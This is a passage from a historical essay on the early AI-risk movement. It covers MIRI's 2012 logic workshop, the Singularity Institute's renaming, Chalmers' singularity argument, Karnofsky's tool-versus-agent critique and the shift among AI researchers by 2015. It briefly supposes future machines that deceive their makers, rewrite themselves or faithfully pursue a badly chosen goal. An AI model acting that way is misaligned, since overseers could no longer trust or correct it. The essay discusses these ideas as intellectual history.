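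In November 2012 the institute held a week-long workshop on such problems. MIRI (2013) listed four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google. They made some progress by replacing certainty with probabilities. Logicians had known since the 1930s that a consistent system of this kind cannot define which of its own sentences are true. The four showed that a system could still assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and be right to within any margin of error, however small. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Christiano was still developing this work almost a year later, and Yudkowsky planned to describe other open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook.

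None of this work involved an existing AI, but the preference for theory was older than the dismissal. Less than a year after the institute's founding, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design that a benevolent machine would need. Whatever their reputation, Yudkowsky and his colleagues had a reason to prefer theory, because they did not think tests could show that a self-improving machine was safe.

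Researchers also had very little to test. Programs that recognised speech or recommended films in 2005 could not deceive their makers or rewrite themselves, so experiments on them would have revealed little about machines that could. Burden describes the field as largely theoretical before 2014, with more experiments after deep learning gave researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like. This timing suggests that a lack of suitable machines delayed experiments more than a lack of respect did.

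Dismissal was probably not the main cause of the institute's taste for mathematics, which persisted after AI researchers began to take an interest. The institute hired Nate Soares, who was working at Google when he attended his first workshop in December 2013. In little more than a year he wrote or co-wrote a dozen papers, six of them for the institute's technical agenda, he recalled in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*. The institute's research still involved more mathematics, formal logic and philosophy than most work in machine learning, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

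Dismissal may have had a smaller, indirect effect. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that he looked for important problems that few people were working on, and that stable goals for self-improving AI had no realistic competitors. If a hundred professors had been studying the problem, he might have chosen a different one. Those professors might also have thought of useful experiments that a handful of logicians and programmers did not.

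### Dropping the word "singularity"

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, discovered the Singularity Institute in 2006 and took its ideas more seriously than Kurzweil's. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he recalls being embarrassed to mention the institute to people because the word "Singularity" set off "insanity alarms". He wrote this years later, mostly in 2014, but it fits the comparisons with religion that critics were making at the time.

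Even so, the institute kept the name for more than twelve years and changed it only as part of a deal. When Kurzweil's Singularity University acquired the Singularity Summit in December 2012, the institute also agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organizations (MIRI, 2013). It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013.

The institute changed its name when it did because of the deal, but it chose such a bland name because of some market research. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The new name was general, like those of several university laboratories, and the institute told supporters who might find it uninformative that this was "a feature, not a bug". In the LessWrong thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a supporter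 welcomed the change because "singularity" had largely lost its meaning and gave newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations".

The Singularity Institute gave up its two best-known public activities at about the same time. The Summit went to Singularity University, and the new Center for Applied Rationality took over the teaching of reasoning. In February 2013, the institute announced that its new website reflected a shift away from "movement-building" (MIRI, 2013). It now wanted to hire mathematicians and computer scientists, so their embarrassment about the word "singularity" mattered more than it had in 2006. The word's reputation influenced the institute's choice of a new name, but without the deal with Singularity University, it might have kept the old one for years.

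### Academic standing

The leaders of both institutions said openly that a university's name was useful. In 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that the Future of Humanity Institute could bring credibility to the subject because it was part of Oxford. Bostrom said that being inside a university made it much easier to interest academics, policymakers and the media, while the Singularity Institute could more easily hire people with unusual backgrounds and run projects like LessWrong.

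Bostrom was a professional philosopher who had already published on existential risk, and he wrote academic papers because that was his job. His Oxford institute was not necessarily set up to make AI risk respectable, and for years AI was only one of its subjects.

David Chalmers, one of the best-known living philosophers of mind, is a better test of the claim. After speaking at the 2009 Summit, he published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. He called human-level machines AI, machines more intelligent than the cleverest human AI+, and machines as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse AI++. His main argument is short:

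1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Every step also assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a war or a decision to stop. A sceptic can therefore say exactly which premise they think is wrong, which was very difficult with Yudkowsky's blog posts. The conclusion is weaker than the Scary Idea because it leaves open whether the machines would be hostile. Chalmers discussed that question separately, along with ways to give machines good values or confine them to a simulated world.

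The journal later published more than 20 responses, followed by Chalmers's reply. Muehlhauser counted Chalmers among the people the Summit had brought in, so the institute did gain some academic attention from it. But Chalmers had his own reasons to be interested, since he had written his doctorate in Douglas Hofstadter's research group, and he didn't need the institute to get a paper published.

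After 2011 the Singularity Institute pursued academic standing more deliberately. One LessWrong reader argued in 2012 that publishing papers would help its staff become the experts whom journalists call for interviews. The claim is therefore right about the institute under Muehlhauser, but not about how Oxford philosophers first became involved.

### Karnofsky's criticism and the institute's reply

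It is also possible that people dismissed the institute because it argued badly and was badly run. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell came close to this view, and his criticism is informative because he did not find the subject absurd. In June 2010, he wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion and "it's a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but he did not think the institute was a good place to send money.

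He explained in the comments that the arguments for giving to it sounded as if they would work equally well whatever the facts were. He compared them to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your money and describes stakes so enormous that even a tiny chance he is telling the truth seems to justify paying.

Nick Beckstead, another commenter, answered that a small chance of success does not make something a mugging. A voter in an American swing state has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and few people think it irrational to vote. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives on average, counting only people already alive. An effort with a 1 in 10 million chance of achieving this would save seven lives on average. Karnofsky replied that he would happily pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance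 of a billion deaths if he had confidence in the figure, but he had no idea how likely the institute was to succeed. Beckstead's calculation also assumes that the effort does not make extinction more likely.

By May 2012, Karnofsky thought that if the institute designed a "Friendly" AGI, the chance of a disastrous outcome would be more than 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant, because other technology would have changed the problem.

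Karnofsky's most original objection was that an AGI need not act on the world. He called software like Google Maps a tool, because it works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. He thought an AGI could run as a tool, which would be much safer and could help people design a safe agent. He complained that the institute and Omohundro both assumed an AGI would be an agent.

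He was equally critical of the organisation, which had few impressive endorsements or achievements and spent most of its time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. He enjoyed the Sequences, but he saw no evidence that the institute's staff and supporters were more rational than other people. He thought that when their arguments failed, they often blamed other people's poor reasoning instead of improving the arguments. Teaching rationality as a route to AI safety risked encouraging this, because it gave supporters a ready-made reason to discount their critics.

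The institute took the criticism unusually well. Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or mistaken in ways it had never clearly explained. The post became the most-upvoted article on LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser wrote that when he became director and called the institute's advisers, most said the institute had never asked for their advice. This made him want to say that it had "tested every method except the method of trying". Yudkowsky said he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Another commenter had seen the same pattern at several small charities and thought it quite normal.

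Yudkowsky conceded less about tools. He accepted that they might be somewhat safer, but thought the word "tool" made a hard mathematical problem sound easy. "Most math kills you", he wrote, and "safe math is rare and hard". Muehlhauser added that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent.

A systems administrator in the comments described from experience how tools become agents. The administrator would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. AI companies later did this similarly, releasing chatbots that answered questions and then allowing them to browse the web, run code and make purchases. Karnofsky was right that very capable systems could begin as tools, but demand for agents was too high for them to remain tools.

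Poor management and unclear writing explain why a sympathetic outsider like Karnofsky refused to recommend the institute. Muehlhauser also admitted that the institute had hardly tried to get impressive endorsements. But most AI researchers knew nothing about its management, and few had followed up I. J. Good's argument either, even though he had been an eminent statistician. A better-run institute would probably have won over more of the people willing to listen, but few people in AI departments were.

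### Why AI researchers had changed their minds by 2015

Selman thought AI researchers had grown more concerned in the five years after the AAAI panel mainly because "machine perception is starting to work (finally!)". For 50 years, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world. Selman said that even Stanley, the car that won the 2005 desert race, "drove around 'blind'". Once machines could see and hear, researchers could connect these older methods to the real world, and progress seemed to accelerate dramatically.

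In 2014, Tomasik predicted that society would come to take AI risk seriously, perhaps gradually. In February 2015, he added a note that this had happened far sooner than he had imagined. He credited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in mid-2014, and the famous people who discussed the danger after it came out, including Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. Almost every major news outlet also ran at least one or two articles about the danger.

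Several earlier events probably helped Bostrom's book find readers when it came out in July 2014. Neural networks had been winning image-recognition contests since 2012, and Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014. That May, Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two physicists had published a newspaper article about the danger. Burden credits both the book and deep learning with attracting talent and money to the field.

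Selman and Tomasik were also explaining different things. Better machine vision is a good reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but it does not show that such AI would be dangerous. Bostrom gave an argument for the danger, but a very similar argument had made little impression on AI researchers in 2008, when their programs could barely recognise a cat. Bostrom's book and its famous admirers made it less embarrassing to agree, but progress in AI seems the more important cause because it first gave researchers a reason to read the argument.

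In January 2015 many prominent researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Jaan Tallinn had co-founded. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which almost any engineer could support. Musk then gave the charity $10 million to distribute to researchers. GiveWell was unsure how many of the signatories believed that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth working on. It reasoned that if they did, the problem deserved more attention, and if they did not, they had signed without thinking much about it, which was also a reason to prepare. The letter would therefore increase GiveWell's concern either way, which made it a weak test of whether that concern was justified.

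GiveWell's own change of mind is better evidence. In January 2014, Karnofsky told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he was interested in global catastrophic risks (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014, *Conversation on existential risk*). His colleagues then looked for sophisticated arguments that AI risk was not worth preparing for, approached senior computer scientists and attended a conference on the subject. By August 2015 they found most of the objections unconvincing. Many critics were still arguing against the idea of a conscious machine driven by negative emotions, when the serious argument was about a machine that faithfully pursued a badly chosen goal.

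The shift was limited. Selman found no consensus among his colleagues about what to do, and the first AI100 report, published in 2016, was still reassuring.

### What was gained and lost

People were already worried about the danger of AI in 2009, before DeepMind existed, so the dates rule out the now common belief that the heads of AI companies invented the danger to advertise their products. Katja Grace, who later surveyed AI researchers about the risk, stayed with the people around the Singularity Institute for a few months that year. She recalls about twenty of them living nearby, and she spent much of her visit arguing with them because she was not convinced that AI was the most important thing to work on.

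The group had used the years of neglect to develop its ideas and find people. Such a small group could not have written *Superintelligence*, staffed new research institutes and advised donors within a few years if it had started from nothing in 2014. Its way of writing also spread. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* describes the blogs that grew out of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong as having "outsized influence in Silicon Valley".

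Some of that influence had the opposite effect from the one Yudkowsky wanted. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wrote that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. Altman credited him with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when few investors would discuss the subject, and playing a part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had an obvious motive for teasing a critic, but Keach Hagey's 2025 account of Yudkowsky and Thiel supports his claim about DeepMind. Because hardly anyone took AGI seriously, those who feared it and those who wanted to build it had few others to talk to.

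MIRI's mathematical research did not produce the safe design it had hoped for. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would focus on policy and public communication, because it thought AI safety research had gone too slowly. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Academic standing did not protect Bostrom's institute either. Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and it closed four years later.

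Other critics object to the movement's origins. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the wish to build AGI and the fear of it grew out of related ideologies, including transhumanism, that they traced to 20th-century eugenics. The science writer Adam Becker made a related criticism in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, where he placed Yudkowsky and Bostrom alongside Kurzweil in a culture that expects technology to save or destroy humanity.

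The early movement was clearly linked to transhumanism, where Bostrom and Yudkowsky both started out. This link helps explain why the movement focused on humanity's distant future and gave little attention to the harm that ordinary software was already doing. It does not explain why Russell, who came to the problem as the author of a standard AI textbook, reached a similar conclusion about machines with the wrong goals.
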